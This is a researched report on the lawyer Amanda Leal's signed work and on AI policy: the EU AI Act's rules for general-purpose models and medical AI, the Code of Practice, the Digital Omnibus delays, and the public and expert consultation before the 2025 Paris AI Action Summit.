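# Amanda Leal on the EU AI Act and International AI Governance

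## Who Amanda Leal is and which work is hers

Amanda Leal is a Brazilian lawyer and political scientist who works on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and voluntary rules that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. She is AI Governance and Policy Specialist at HealthAI, a non-profit in Geneva that helps governments regulate AI in health. Before that she was an associate at The Future Society, a think tank in the US and Europe. Her employers have published a good deal on the European Union's AI law, public consultation and the coordination of AI rules between countries. She has published much less under her own name, and readers can easily credit her with her colleagues' work.

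The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, puts duties on those who make or use "high-risk" systems, and adds separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose AI models. These models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, can do many tasks, and other firms build them into their own products. The AI Office, a body inside the European Commission, supervises the general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the rest. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* places the Act alongside a network of national AI safety institutes, a binding Council of Europe convention and a United Nations compact.

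### Career

Leal earned her law degree from the Universidade Federal do Rio Grande do Sul in Brazil, according to the Université de Montréal's profile, *Amanda Leal* (2024). The fullest account of her career is *Amanda Leal*, a profile on OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). She qualified for the Brazilian bar, gave legal advice and did advocacy for public institutions and non-profits in Brazil, and then handled legal advice and operations for education-technology companies in Latin America. She also earned a master's degree in political science from the Université de Montréal, which the university calls an MA and the OECD an MSc. Neither profile dates the degrees or the early jobs, so it is unclear whether the master's came before or after the education-technology work.

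Leal's earliest datable job was at Mila, the Quebec AI institute in Montreal founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. She was a researcher and project manager on its AI for Humanity team. In this period she contributed to two joint publications by Mila and United Nations bodies. *AI & Cities* (Koseki, Jameson and colleagues, 2022) gives guidance to local governments, and *Missing Links in AI Governance* (Prud'homme, Régis and Farnadi, 2023) collects essays from an open call that Mila and UNESCO launched in 2021. These dates put her at Mila from roughly 2021 to 2022. At some point she also did research for the Global Observatory on Urban AI, a project on the use of AI in cities.

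The Future Society came next. Idealist's *The Future Society* describes it as an independent non-profit that does research, advises governments and companies, and runs international forums. In 2019 it and ELONtech founded the Athens Roundtable, a yearly meeting on AI and the rule of law. The Future Society's *Fourth Edition of The Athens Roundtable Program* (2022) sets out the meeting's aims. The organisation has also worked on Rwanda's national AI policy and on workshops for national strategies in Tunisia and Ghana.

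The date Leal joined The Future Society is uncertain. A new-year post from early 2023 on its website includes an image file named "Amanda" from an October 2022 folder. This is weak evidence that she started in autumn 2022, since the file gives only a first name. She had probably joined by October 2023, when OECD.AI published her article about that year's Athens Roundtable. The first firm date is 29 May 2024, when she spoke on a UNESCO panel as "Amanda Leal of the Future Society", according to Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C10* (2024), an automatically generated record of the session. Ricardo Baptista Leite, the head of HealthAI, was on the same panel. The university profile still listed her at The Future Society on 26 August 2024.

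She next appears as a HealthAI employee, in an interview with the podcast Narratives of Purpose from a digital health conference in Paris. The host mentions June but not the year. It was probably 2025, because Leal was still at The Future Society in August 2024, and by December 2025 HealthAI had published a landscape report in *AI Governance in Health* with her name first on the title page (Leal, Kohan and Yap, 2025). If so, she changed jobs between late August 2024 and June 2025. The Future Society's consultation for the Paris AI Action Summit opened in that period, in September 2024, and the final report followed around December, so her dates alone don't show whether she worked on it.

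HealthAI grew out of the International Digital Health and AI Research Collaborative, or I-DAIR. It works with national governments to review their rules and institutions for health technology, propose changes and train officials. HealthAI argues in *Why we do it* that weak governance lets harm through and also slows useful technology, because health authorities hesitate to approve AI products without better evidence of safety and developers have no clear route to certification. It also brings regulators and others together, and in November 2026 it held a forum in London for more than 250 participants from 46 countries.

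Leal also sits on the OECD.AI expert group on AI, data and privacy. Both the 2024 university profile and HealthAI's *Our Team* list this membership, so she held it before she moved to HealthAI and kept it afterwards. The OECD therefore counts her among its outside experts, but her membership doesn't mean she wrote the group's papers.

### What carries her name

This report treats a view as Leal's own if she said it herself or signed the text that contains it. A text she signed with others is weaker evidence than an interview, because it shows what she was willing to endorse but not which ideas she contributed. The report does not attribute an organisation's position to her just because she worked there at the time.

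On that test she has four signed texts, two of them chapters in *Missing Links*, and a supporting part in two larger volumes.

| Work | Date | Her part |
|---|---|---|
| "The AI industry through the lens of ethics and fairness", chapter in Prud’homme and colleagues | 2023 | Co-author, with Golnoosh Farnadi and Rebecca Salganik |
| "Innovation ecosystems for socially beneficial AI", chapter in Prud’homme and colleagues | 2023 | Co-author, with Yoshua Bengio, Allison Cohen, Benjamin Prud'homme and Noah Oder |
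| "Bridging the gap in AI governance and the rule of law", article on OECD.AI | October 2023 | On OECD.AI's list of her publications |
| *AI Governance in Health*, by Leal and colleagues | December 2025 | First of three names on the title page |
| *AI & Cities*, by Koseki and colleagues | 2022 | One of 11 "Authors", below six "Lead Authors" |
| *Missing Links in AI Governance*, the whole volume | March 2023 | "Coordination" |

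Leal co-authored two of the 18 chapters in *Missing Links*, though her university and HealthAI biographies both say she co-authored the book. The credits page names six editors and lists her separately, for coordination, and the editors thank her for "tireless coordination work". The book gives her name as Amanda Leal de Lima Alves, so a search for "Amanda Leal" can miss her chapters.

### *Missing Links in AI Governance*

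The book has no single thesis. Prud’homme and colleagues wanted to move the discussion from what people already know about AI to what they don't, and they describe the result as a space for "opposing, novel and nuanced views". The chapters cover outside audits of AI systems, Indigenous rights, deepfakes, autonomous weapons and the place of the Global South in AI governance. In its launch statement, Mila (2023) said their common message is that societies urgently need better governance of AI, with human rights at the centre. Leal coordinated the volume, but that doesn't show whether she agrees with its arguments, such as one chapter's call to regulate autonomous weapons.

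The chapter with Bengio is a better guide. Bengio and colleagues endorse the push to regulate harmful AI, then set it aside to discuss what governments should pay for. They argue that companies build what is profitable, so AI that would do a lot of good but earn little revenue doesn't get built, and that only the state has enough influence to change this at the necessary scale.

Their main example is antibiotics. They cite an estimate that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.27 million deaths in 2019, and a 2014 forecast of 10 million deaths a year by 2050. Yet a company that develops a drug against a new resistant strain faces a poor market. Few patients carry the strain at first, and an effective drug keeps that number low by stopping the spread. Doctors rightly hold the new drug in reserve so that bacteria don't adapt to it too. Antibiotics also sell at low prices. A new drug takes about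 ten years to develop, so a company that waits until enough people are infected to make the investment profitable starts late.

AI could shorten that search by screening many more candidate molecules, but the chapter describes three obstacles. Companies keep their datasets private. Start-ups and researchers in the Global South lack access to AI expertise. University laboratories are mostly small, and their students and professors choose their own topics, which suits exploratory research better than work towards a fixed goal. The chapter's seven recommendations therefore aim to widen AI skills, get disciplines working together and reward those who contribute. Public support would come with conditions such as open science, so that others can use the results.

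The chapter frames all this as a "tragedy of the commons", the economist William Forster Lloyd's story of farmers who each graze too many cattle on shared land until the grass is gone. The analogy is loose, because Lloyd's farmers need a limit on their use of an existing resource, while the antibiotics case calls for money to produce something useful that nobody is making. The chapter's proposals address this lack of production, and the argument doesn't need the analogy. It is harder to say how much of the argument is about AI. According to a footnote in the chapter, Sweden, Germany and the US are already piloting new ways to pay for antibiotics. If those pilots succeed, they will repair the market whether or not anyone uses AI in the laboratory.

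Leal's chapter with Farnadi and Salganik covers the challenges and opportunities of fairness and ethics in the AI industry. The topic matches one of the research interests on her OECD profile, and in the Paris interview she said she had studied the industry's gender gap in 2021.

### *AI & Cities*

UN-Habitat, the United Nations programme for cities, published this 124-page white paper with Mila in 2022. The agency's summary page, *AI & Cities* (2022), starts from the premise that AI is arriving in cities fast, "often with significant risks and little oversight". The partners presented the paper at the Urban Economy Forum in Toronto, according to Mila's *AI and Cities*.

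Koseki and colleagues wrote the paper for city officials who have to decide whether to buy or build an AI system. They give officials a way to judge for themselves "where, and whether" AI is appropriate, on the grounds that a town may have less capacity to assess risk than a national government. They don't recommend particular systems. The paper first surveys uses of AI, from forecasting electricity demand to tracking disease outbreaks. Its core is a risk framework in five phases: framing, design, implementation, deployment and maintenance. Each risk comes with questions for the officials to work through. The paper's central claim is that a system's success depends as much on its social and political setting as on good technical specifications. Koseki and colleagues also hold that a worthy purpose doesn't make a system responsible, since an "AI for good" project can still reproduce inequality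 if its designers are careless about data or about whom they involve.

It is impossible to say how much of this is Leal's, because the credits don't assign sections to people. She is first of the 11 authors, but that doesn't indicate a larger contribution, since the list is alphabetical by first name. Adapting to local conditions is a recurring theme. The city paper tells officials to start from the local context, the chapter with Bengio asks readers to respect each country's circumstances, and Leal herself told Narratives of Purpose that HealthAI must "adapt to the realities on the ground". The idea is common in UN documents, so this is modest evidence of a personal conviction, though it is consistent over several years and two employers.

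### What her employers published

Most of the writing on the EU AI Act associated with Leal falls into this category. In 2023 The Future Society published *Giving Agency to the AI Act*, on enforcement, and *A Blueprint for the European AI Office*. In 2025 it published recommendations on the Code of Practice, the voluntary text that providers of general-purpose models can use to show they comply with the Act, and a study of how the Act applies to AI agents. The consultation for the Paris summit also falls into this category.

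None of Leal's three profiles lists any of these publications, and OECD.AI has only the Athens Roundtable article under her name. Her job also suggests that they are not hers. The university profile says she worked "in international AI governance", and The Future Society has separate EU and global teams. Tech Policy Press' *Kathrin Gardhouse* describes a colleague who works with both teams and advises on implementing the Act for general-purpose models, but no comparable description of Leal mentions the Act. Leal had very probably left the think tank before it responded to the final Code in July 2025.

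The same caution applies to HealthAI's work. *Mapping AI Governance in Health* (Arbelaez Ossa and Yap, 2024), the agency's earlier survey of the field, covers much of the same ground as the 2025 landscape report, and Peiling Yap, HealthAI's chief scientist, is an author of both. The survey dates from October 2024, when Leal may not yet have worked there. Arbelaez Ossa and Yap wrote its main sections and their colleague Yi-Roe Tan wrote several other parts, so the findings are theirs, not Leal's.

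## Putting the EU AI Act into practice

The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models apply however a model is later used, while its high-risk duties depend on a system's purpose and cover many medical devices. Leal's one signed study of the Act concerns the high-risk duties. In *Harnessing AI for Health and Economic Competitiveness*, Leal, Kohan and Yap (2026) examined how France, Germany, Italy and Spain are applying the Act to health. She has no known signed text on the Code of Practice or the AI Office, and she had apparently changed employer before the experts finished the Code.

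### The two routes

Article 53 of the Act covers every provider of a general-purpose model. Providers must write technical documentation, give the firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failure or misuse could do harm across the EU. Providers of these models must also test them, including by trying to make them fail. They must reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

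The Act presumes that a model belongs in this second group if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The amount of computation used in training is only a rough guide to danger, so a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

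Software that reads chest scans illustrates how the AI Act's high-risk rules work. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) covers software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, even if it isn't part of hardware. Leal and colleagues explain that most AI software of this kind falls into Class IIa or higher, so a notified body, an organisation that a government has authorised to check products, must assess it before sale. This requirement also makes the software high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. Its maker must then manage risks throughout the product's life, use training scans that represent the patients it will serve, keep records, and design the software so that a doctor can oversee it.

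Whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends, as shown by its labels, instructions and advertising, so a general chatbot doesn't become one just because someone asks it about a cough. The company behind the chatbot owes the Article 53 duties for the underlying model, and the Article 55 duties too if the model passes the systemic-risk threshold, but these duties don't include a clinical trial of its medical advice. The chatbot must also make clear to users that they are dealing with AI.

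A patient could upload a chest scan to the chatbot and ask whether it shows a tumour. The answer might matter as much to that patient as one from the specialised software, but no notified body would have checked the chatbot for this use. If the company began to promote the chatbot for reading scans, it would also have to meet the device rules, and the high-risk duties would then apply. Annex III of the Act separately lists uses that are high-risk whether or not the product is a device, including emergency triage of patients. The Future Society has also argued that ChatGPT is both a search engine and a platform, and should face the strictest duties of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.

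The two routes now run on very different timetables. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay the high-risk duties, because the technical standards that companies need to show compliance weren't ready. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Duties | Old date | Date now |
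|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| AI Office's enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling users of new systems that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In December 2026, the chatbot's provider already has duties that the AI Office can enforce. The maker of the chest-scan software has about 20 months before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, but it has to meet the device rules in the meantime.

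### The Code of Practice and the AI Office

Articles 53 and 55 are short and may leave a company unsure how much testing or documentation is enough. The Code of Practice gives more detailed answers. The AI Office appointed independent experts to chair four working groups, and drafting began in September 2024. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the experts based their first draft partly on a public consultation. The draft came out on 14 November 2024, and two more followed by March 2025.

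About 1,000 people and organisations from industry, universities and civil society took part. They could comment on each draft, and the chairs then revised the text. Model providers also had their own workshops, which the European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists as a source of feedback alongside the survey and the working-group meetings. The Act set a deadline of 2 May 2025 for the Code, but the experts delivered it on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties on general-purpose models began to apply. The Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, approved it just before those duties took effect, according to Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act’s Code of Practice*.

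The final Code has three chapters. Two of them apply to all providers of general-purpose models:

- **Transparency** comes with a standard form on which providers document their models.
- **Copyright** asks them to respect website owners' machine-readable refusals when collecting training data, to reduce the risk that a model reproduces protected works, and to handle complaints.

The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. They must write a framework in advance for judging whether a risk is acceptable, then assess each model against it and report the results to the AI Office. They must always consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

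The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than other providers get. A company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's obligations and prove its compliance another way.

The AI Office can ask any provider for documents, test its model, and require it to fix a problem or withdraw the model from the EU market. The Commission can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models that were on the market before August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027.

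The Omnibus extended the AI Office's oversight from models to some products built on them. As Cooley explains, the office now has sole authority over an AI system when the same company or corporate group develops both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. National authorities keep the lead in a few fields, such as policing and finance. A company that builds a chatbot on its own model will therefore usually have one supervisor for both.

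#### Who shaped the Code

Amin Oueslati, then a senior associate at The Future Society, and Paul Nemitz, a former director at the Commission, criticized the end of the drafting process in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025). They wrote that the Commission had held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and had shown the latest version of the text only to them. They argued that these companies were threatening not to sign in order to dilute the Code. Meta had announced in February 2025 that it wouldn't sign, months before the text was final.

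They advised against continuing to treat signatures as the measure of success. They pointed out that the Commission could give the Code general validity without the companies' consent, and that anyone who wants to sell in Europe must obey the Act anyway. They also expected companies to comply eventually, after complaining at first. Google once said it couldn't handle requests to remove search results under the "right to be forgotten", but it now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

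Nemitz and Oueslati give no dates or details of the private meetings, so a reader can't judge from their article how much the companies changed the draft. The provider workshops were publicly known, and there was a reason to hold them, since providers know how their models work and will have to carry out the measures. Exclusive access to a draft is harder to defend, because other participants can't respond to changes they haven't seen.

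The companies argue that the Code is too demanding. When Meta confirmed in July 2025 that it would not sign, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. Google signed, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that slow approvals, departures from EU copyright law and requirements that exposed trade secrets could hold back the development of models in Europe. Amazon and Microsoft also signed, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*.

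Signing the Code is voluntary, but Nemitz and Oueslati themselves say that proving compliance another way takes extensive effort, so a company that finds the Code excessive may still feel it has little choice but to sign. On the other hand, Google's signature fits their prediction that companies would complain and then comply. The burden will be easier to judge once the AI Office has handled some cases, including one involving a large provider that hasn't signed the Code.

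The argument over who sets the rules also applies to the Code, which requires providers of the most advanced models to meet the "state of the art" in safety and security. Somebody has to decide what that is. In a May 2026 memo, *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management*, The Future Society argued for treating it as a process that a wide community of experts moves forward. This would stop a handful of companies from setting the legal standard through their own practices. It would also make providers less certain that today's tests will still be good enough next year.

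### HealthAI's study of four countries

HealthAI's *Turning the EU AI Act into action for health across Europe* (2026) shifts the focus from Brussels to the national authorities that have to apply the high-risk rules. It lists Leal as "Lead Author", alongside Paula Eugenia Kohan, a health and technology lawyer at the Latin American centre CLIAS, and Peiling Yap. The study is Leal's fifth signed text and the best evidence of her views on the Act. According to its disclaimer, the analysis isn't necessarily HealthAI's official view, which is another reason to credit the authors and not the agency.

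The paper draws on laws, strategies, guidance and research published up to April 2026. It also uses 20 off-the-record consultations with officials, academics, companies and civil society groups, a conference panel, and a roundtable of 25 people. It doesn't break down the 20 consultations by country or sector, and readers can't check who said what. The consultations are more useful for spotting problems than for showing how common they are.

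Roche and Philips, which both sell medical technology, paid for the study, and an employee of each reviewed it. HealthAI says it kept full editorial independence, but both companies have an interest in how the EU regulates AI in devices. That interest is relevant to the study's discussion of simpler rules.

Its main finding is that companies' duties take effect before the standards, assessors and data that would help them comply are ready. Technical standards are incomplete. The 51 notified bodies that governments have authorised under the MDR already have a backlog, and they need extra expertise in AI and data science before they can assess products under the AI Act. Not all of them are applying to do so. The European Health Data Space, which will let developers train AI on health records from across the EU, won't cover most types of data until March 2029.

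The Omnibus has eased part of this problem since the study came out. The Commission plans to set up a network of experts on using AI in healthcare by the end of 2027. That would have been too late under the old date for the duties on devices, but is early enough under the new one if the Commission keeps to its plan. The health data space will still arrive seven months after those duties begin.

#### Dual supervision

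Leal and colleagues' other main finding is that none of the four countries had tested dual supervision in practice. Under this arrangement, a medical device with AI in it answers to both the authority that enforces the AI Act and the regulator that already oversees medical devices.

| Country | AI authority | Device regulator | Position in spring 2026 | Notified bodies for devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
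| France | Several, with the consumer protection directorate (DGCCRF) coordinating | ANSM | No formal designation of an AI authority | 2 |
| Germany | Federal Network Agency (BNetzA) | BfArM | Bill waiting for parliament | 10 |
| Italy | Cybersecurity agency (ACN), with the digital agency (AgID) overseeing assessment bodies | Health ministry and regional authorities | National AI law in force, full power to impose penalties still pending | 11 |
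| Spain | AESIA, a dedicated AI agency | AEMPS | AESIA able to impose penalties since August 2025 | 1 |

Suppose the chest-scan software misses tumours more often in women than in men because most of its training scans came from men. The device regulator could treat this as a safety defect, while the AI authority could treat it as a breach of the Act's rules on training data. Each might wait for the other to act, or they might give the maker conflicting orders. The authors worry most that both will wait, leaving nobody fully responsible and the gap hidden until a patient is harmed.

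Their remedy, the first of five recommendations, is for the two authorities to work through invented cases together before the duties apply. This would cost little, and the delay to August 2028 leaves time for it. No country could have tested its system on a real case before the duties existed, so the finding is less damning than it may sound. Germany has come closest to a rehearsal. Its network agency, its data protection commissioner and the state of Hesse simulated a regulatory "sandbox", a scheme in which companies try out products under a regulator's guidance. They used cases from real start-ups and produced a roadmap of how the Act and the MDR fit together. But the device regulator, BfArM, was not a partner, so the pilot didn't test how the two supervisors would share a case.

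The second recommendation is that the Commission and member states coordinate their reimbursement systems, above all to help small companies that can't negotiate with each country or region in turn. A product can pass every legal check and still go unused because no insurer or hospital budget covers it. Germany has a fast route to reimbursement for digital health applications, called DiGA, with 58 products listed in December 2025. It mostly covers therapy and remote monitoring, so the chest-scan software would probably not qualify. France has a comparable scheme, while Spain and Italy have no national fast route. Nemitz and Oueslati cite a similar point from Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, who said that Europe's main problem is a fragmented market and slow adoption, not regulation.

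The remaining recommendations are more general. The Commission should explain how the AI Act, the MDR and the health data space fit together, since two of its departments share responsibility for them. Countries should learn from one another, for instance from Spain's sandbox or Germany's payment scheme. Governments should consult patients, health workers and companies when deciding how to enforce the rules. The last two recommendations are hard to disagree with, and the study gives few details of who would pay for the work or what would count as success.

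In a brief comment at the launch, Leal said the EU was heading in the right direction and that the study focused on "institutional coordination and enforcement capacity". On this evidence, she supports the Act and thinks governments have prepared for it too slowly.

### Merging the duties into device law

Dual supervision of devices would matter much less if the AI Act's high-risk duties became part of the MDR. The Commission proposed this in December 2025 as part of its plan to revise the rules on devices and in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* explains that the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to these products. Instead, the Commission would write AI requirements into device law, "taking Chapter III of the AI Act into account", and each product would go through a single assessment.

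Device makers say that the present arrangement makes them do the same work twice. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the industry's trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that detects cancer in tissue samples. The software's maker must already prove that it works clinically and monitor it after sale, and the association argues that a separate AI procedure would repeat this without making patients safer. The argument about paperwork is weaker than it looks, because joint guidance from EU device and AI officials in June 2025 already lets makers use one set of technical documents for both laws. The argument is stronger on supervision, where two authorities would still have to agree.

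Civil society groups fear that the move would weaken or remove protections. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations, and that copying the Act's requirements into device law wouldn't solve the problem. Much depends on what the Commission would write, since a duty to take the Act's requirements into account is looser than a duty to reproduce them. Lawmakers would be giving up existing rules before anyone has drafted their replacements.

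Leal and colleagues report both sides but lean slightly towards a merger, saying that the EU should consider further integration as a potential solution. In her own slides, *Translating the EU AI Act into action*, Yap went further than anything Leal has signed, telling her audience that the merger "could adequately solve" the overlap between the two laws.

The industry's first attempt to secure a merger failed. Parliament wanted one in the Omnibus, but the member states' governments opposed it, and the deal of 7 May 2026 kept medical devices under the Act, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026). The deal exempted machinery. For devices, negotiators agreed only that the Commission could limit the Act's requirements where device law already has similar ones, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus provisional deal announced*.

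The dispute has now moved to the revision of device law. Parliament's health committee has backed most of the Commission's plan, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, responded that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could put patients at risk. Its members include notified bodies that earn money from such checks, but their income is not the only reason for concern about reducing them. The plan would also move some medical software into the lowest risk class, which requires no review by a notified body. Under the present wording of Article 6(1), that software would also stop being high-risk under the AI Act, even without a merger. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027, according to the Council of the European Union (2026). It must then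 agree a final text with the member states.

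## Consulting citizens and experts before the Paris summit

Leal and her co-authors ended their 2026 study of the AI Act by asking governments to consult patients, health workers and companies. The Future Society had already helped run a much larger consultation for the AI Action Summit, which France hosted in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The summit's participants came from more than 100 countries, according to the summit statement published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025).

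Make.org, a French organisation that runs civic consultations online, collected ideas from the public, while the think tank The Future Society consulted experts. They had three French partners: the AI & Society Institute at the university ENS-PSL, Sciences Po's Tech & Global Affairs Innovation Hub, and the French Digital Council, a government advisory body. *Citizens and Experts Unite*, The Future Society's summary of the final report, calls this the most extensive engagement before any global AI summit. Only two earlier summits in the series had taken place, in the UK and South Korea.

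### How the public took part

From mid-September to 4 November 2024, Make.org asked visitors to its website how they would make AI work for the public good. Participants could submit a short proposal or vote on other people's, choosing for, against or neutral. They could also mark a proposal as a favourite, realistic, obvious or nonsense.

According to Make.org's report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024), 11,661 participants cast 121,325 votes and submitted 575 proposals, of which Make.org validated 502. Make.org's results page, however, gives the number of proposals as 649. Participants cast about ten votes each on average, so most judged only a small part of the list.

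Make.org then sorted the proposals by vote. Those with more than 60% in favour went into a "consensus zone". Those with less than 60% in favour and more than 15% against went into a "controversy zone". Make.org set aside proposals that more than 60% of voters opposed, or on which more than 40% were neutral. To remove borderline cases, it kept consensus proposals only if they had over 63% in favour, and controversial ones only if they had under 55% in favour and over 20% against. Finally, it grouped similar proposals into 15 popular and 9 controversial ideas.

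The most popular idea, with 86% agreement, was to monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society. Harmonising ethics and global governance had 85%, and strengthening the legal framework had 81%. Participants voted on individual proposals, not on these ideas, which Make.org later assembled from the proposals. The top idea combines 34 of them. Make.org had already removed every consensus proposal with 63% support or less, so a popular idea was almost bound to score well above that.

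The controversial proposals are more informative because they show where participants disagreed. One proposal to stop using AI altogether had 49% in favour and 39% against. Another, to use AI to simplify all administrative procedures, split voters evenly at 43% each. Easing paperwork with AI was the subject people raised most often, with 56 proposals, but it isn't among the five priorities the organisers took to the summit.

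Other suggestions were left out earlier. The 24 ideas together contain at most 360 of the 502 validated proposals, so more than a quarter are missing.

### The experts and the five priorities

The Future Society consulted more than 200 experts from universities, non-profits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. It published an interim report based on the first 84 and scheduled the complete analysis for the sixth Athens Roundtable, on 9 December 2024.

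That meeting took place at the OECD's headquarters in Paris. Greece's digital minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, told participants that the power of AI must be spread among everyone and not concentrated in a few hands, the Greek technology news site Infocom (2024) reported. The day's discussions produced 15 recommendations on international coordination and accountability, according to the publications list in *Tereza Zoumpalova*, a staff profile from The Future Society.

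The organisers combined the public and expert results into five priority areas:

| Priority area | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Global governance with many kinds of participants | An international scientific cooperation on AI risks, and a stronger role for civil society and the Global South |
| Shared standards for safe AI | A report card on AI companies' commitments, and clear thresholds for oversight |
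| Universal AI education | A global initiative on AI education and critical thinking, and a task force on disruption to jobs |
| Environmental sustainability | A "GreenAI Leaderboard" and mandatory efficiency standards |
| AI in the public interest | Targeted use in healthcare, climate action and the fight against disinformation |

Some of these had clear support from both the public and the experts. For example, members of the public had suggested regular reports on AI like those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which is close to the scientific cooperation the experts supported.

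Participants liked the idea of training people to use AI ethically and recognise its biases, but they were divided over bringing AI into school curricula, which the heading "Universal AI Education" does not show. A proposal for teachers, from secondary school onwards, to take AI courses and use AI in lessons had 40% in favour and 42% against. The popular idea about training also includes mandatory introductory courses in schools, so whether a proposal counted as agreed or controversial depended partly on how Make.org grouped it with others.

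The report card probably owes more to the experts. Companies had made safety promises at the earlier summits, but nobody was responsible for checking whether they kept them. The card would fill this gap. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops ways to examine AI systems without exposing private data, submitted ideas for verifying such promises. It says in *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* that its submission inspired four of the report's recommendations, including the card and global auditing standards. If so, a good submission from one organisation could become a recommendation. That is a sensible way to use expertise, but it means that a proposal's inclusion in the final report doesn't show how many of the 200 experts supported it.

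### What the summit delivered

The Future Society later assessed which priorities the summit had delivered and where gaps remained. In *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues, 2025), three Future Society staff and a colleague from the French think tank Renaissance Numérique credit the summit with launching the Current AI foundation, observatories of AI's effects on the workforce, and an AI Energy Score Leaderboard. But they warn that major risks will probably go unchecked without concrete, enforceable rules.

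The energy leaderboard is the closest match to anything in the consultation. It covers only half of the environmental request, though, since a leaderboard lets people compare models but doesn't oblige anyone to make them efficient. On jobs, the summit also produced a pledge under which companies promise to invest in workers, protect their privacy and train them, according to Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit*. Current AI, which is meant to build AI in the public interest, fits the fifth priority. Its founding members include Kenya, Germany and Chile, as reported in techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?*

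The summit delivered less on global governance. *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that 61 countries and regional blocs signed the final declaration. The US and the UK refused to sign. A British spokesperson complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, which the consultation had asked the summit to provide. France also wanted to attract investors, and announced commitments of more than €109 billion for its AI sector.

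Civil society groups had further complaints. DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) argued that stakeholders had limited opportunities at the summit and that engaging them directly would have been more constructive. In *AI Action Summit*, the digital rights group Access Now welcomed Current AI but regretted that the event didn't put human rights, or the people AI harms, at its centre. The wide consultation beforehand evidently didn't guarantee these groups much of a role at the summit itself.

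It is also hard to say how much the consultation influenced the results that do match. Make.org promised only that the summit's working groups would receive the findings. France might have backed an energy leaderboard or a public-interest foundation anyway. To show influence, the organisers would need to identify a working group that changed its plans because of what citizens or experts said.

Demand for the report card continued. At a side event on 11 February, 61 participants proposed ways to fill gaps in AI governance, and Jeanmaire and colleagues then asked civil society organisations to rank ten of the proposals. The 44 that replied ranked binding "red lines" for dangerous systems first. Independent audits, with checks on companies' safety commitments and penalties for breaking them, came second, and holding more summits came last.

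Outside researchers have shown that something like the card is feasible. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight promises they made to the US government in 2023. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83%. The average was only 17% for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The researchers relied on what companies had disclosed, so a company may have scored low because it kept its security measures secret, not because it broke its promise. An official report card would be more useful if governments could persuade companies to provide the missing evidence.

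### What such a consultation can show

The people who chose to answer Make.org's online consultation probably care about AI more than most. Older people were also overrepresented. Those aged 55 or over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the French population, while those aged 25 to 44 cast 18% and make up 29%. The Future Society describes the participants as citizens "worldwide", which fits poorly with a comparison to France's population alone.

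Occupation may matter more than age. Make.org recorded whether participants were ordinary citizens, academics or members of civil society groups, but its breakdown doesn't cover their jobs. The Digital Council's successor, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, later ran its own online consultation, with 6,122 respondents. It admits in *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter* that managers and senior professionals made up 45% of them and manual workers 0.4%. If the Paris consultation had a similar bias, it would have missed many workers with a direct interest in how AI affects their jobs.

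Having more participants doesn't solve this. Make.org's next French consultation on AI, *Dialogue national IA* (2025), attracted 33,922 people, almost three times as many, but they too had volunteered. A larger group can contribute more ideas, and the method works best for finding concerns that officials have overlooked, such as the paperwork that so many people mentioned. Governments can't use it to measure what share of the public wants AI stopped or regulated.

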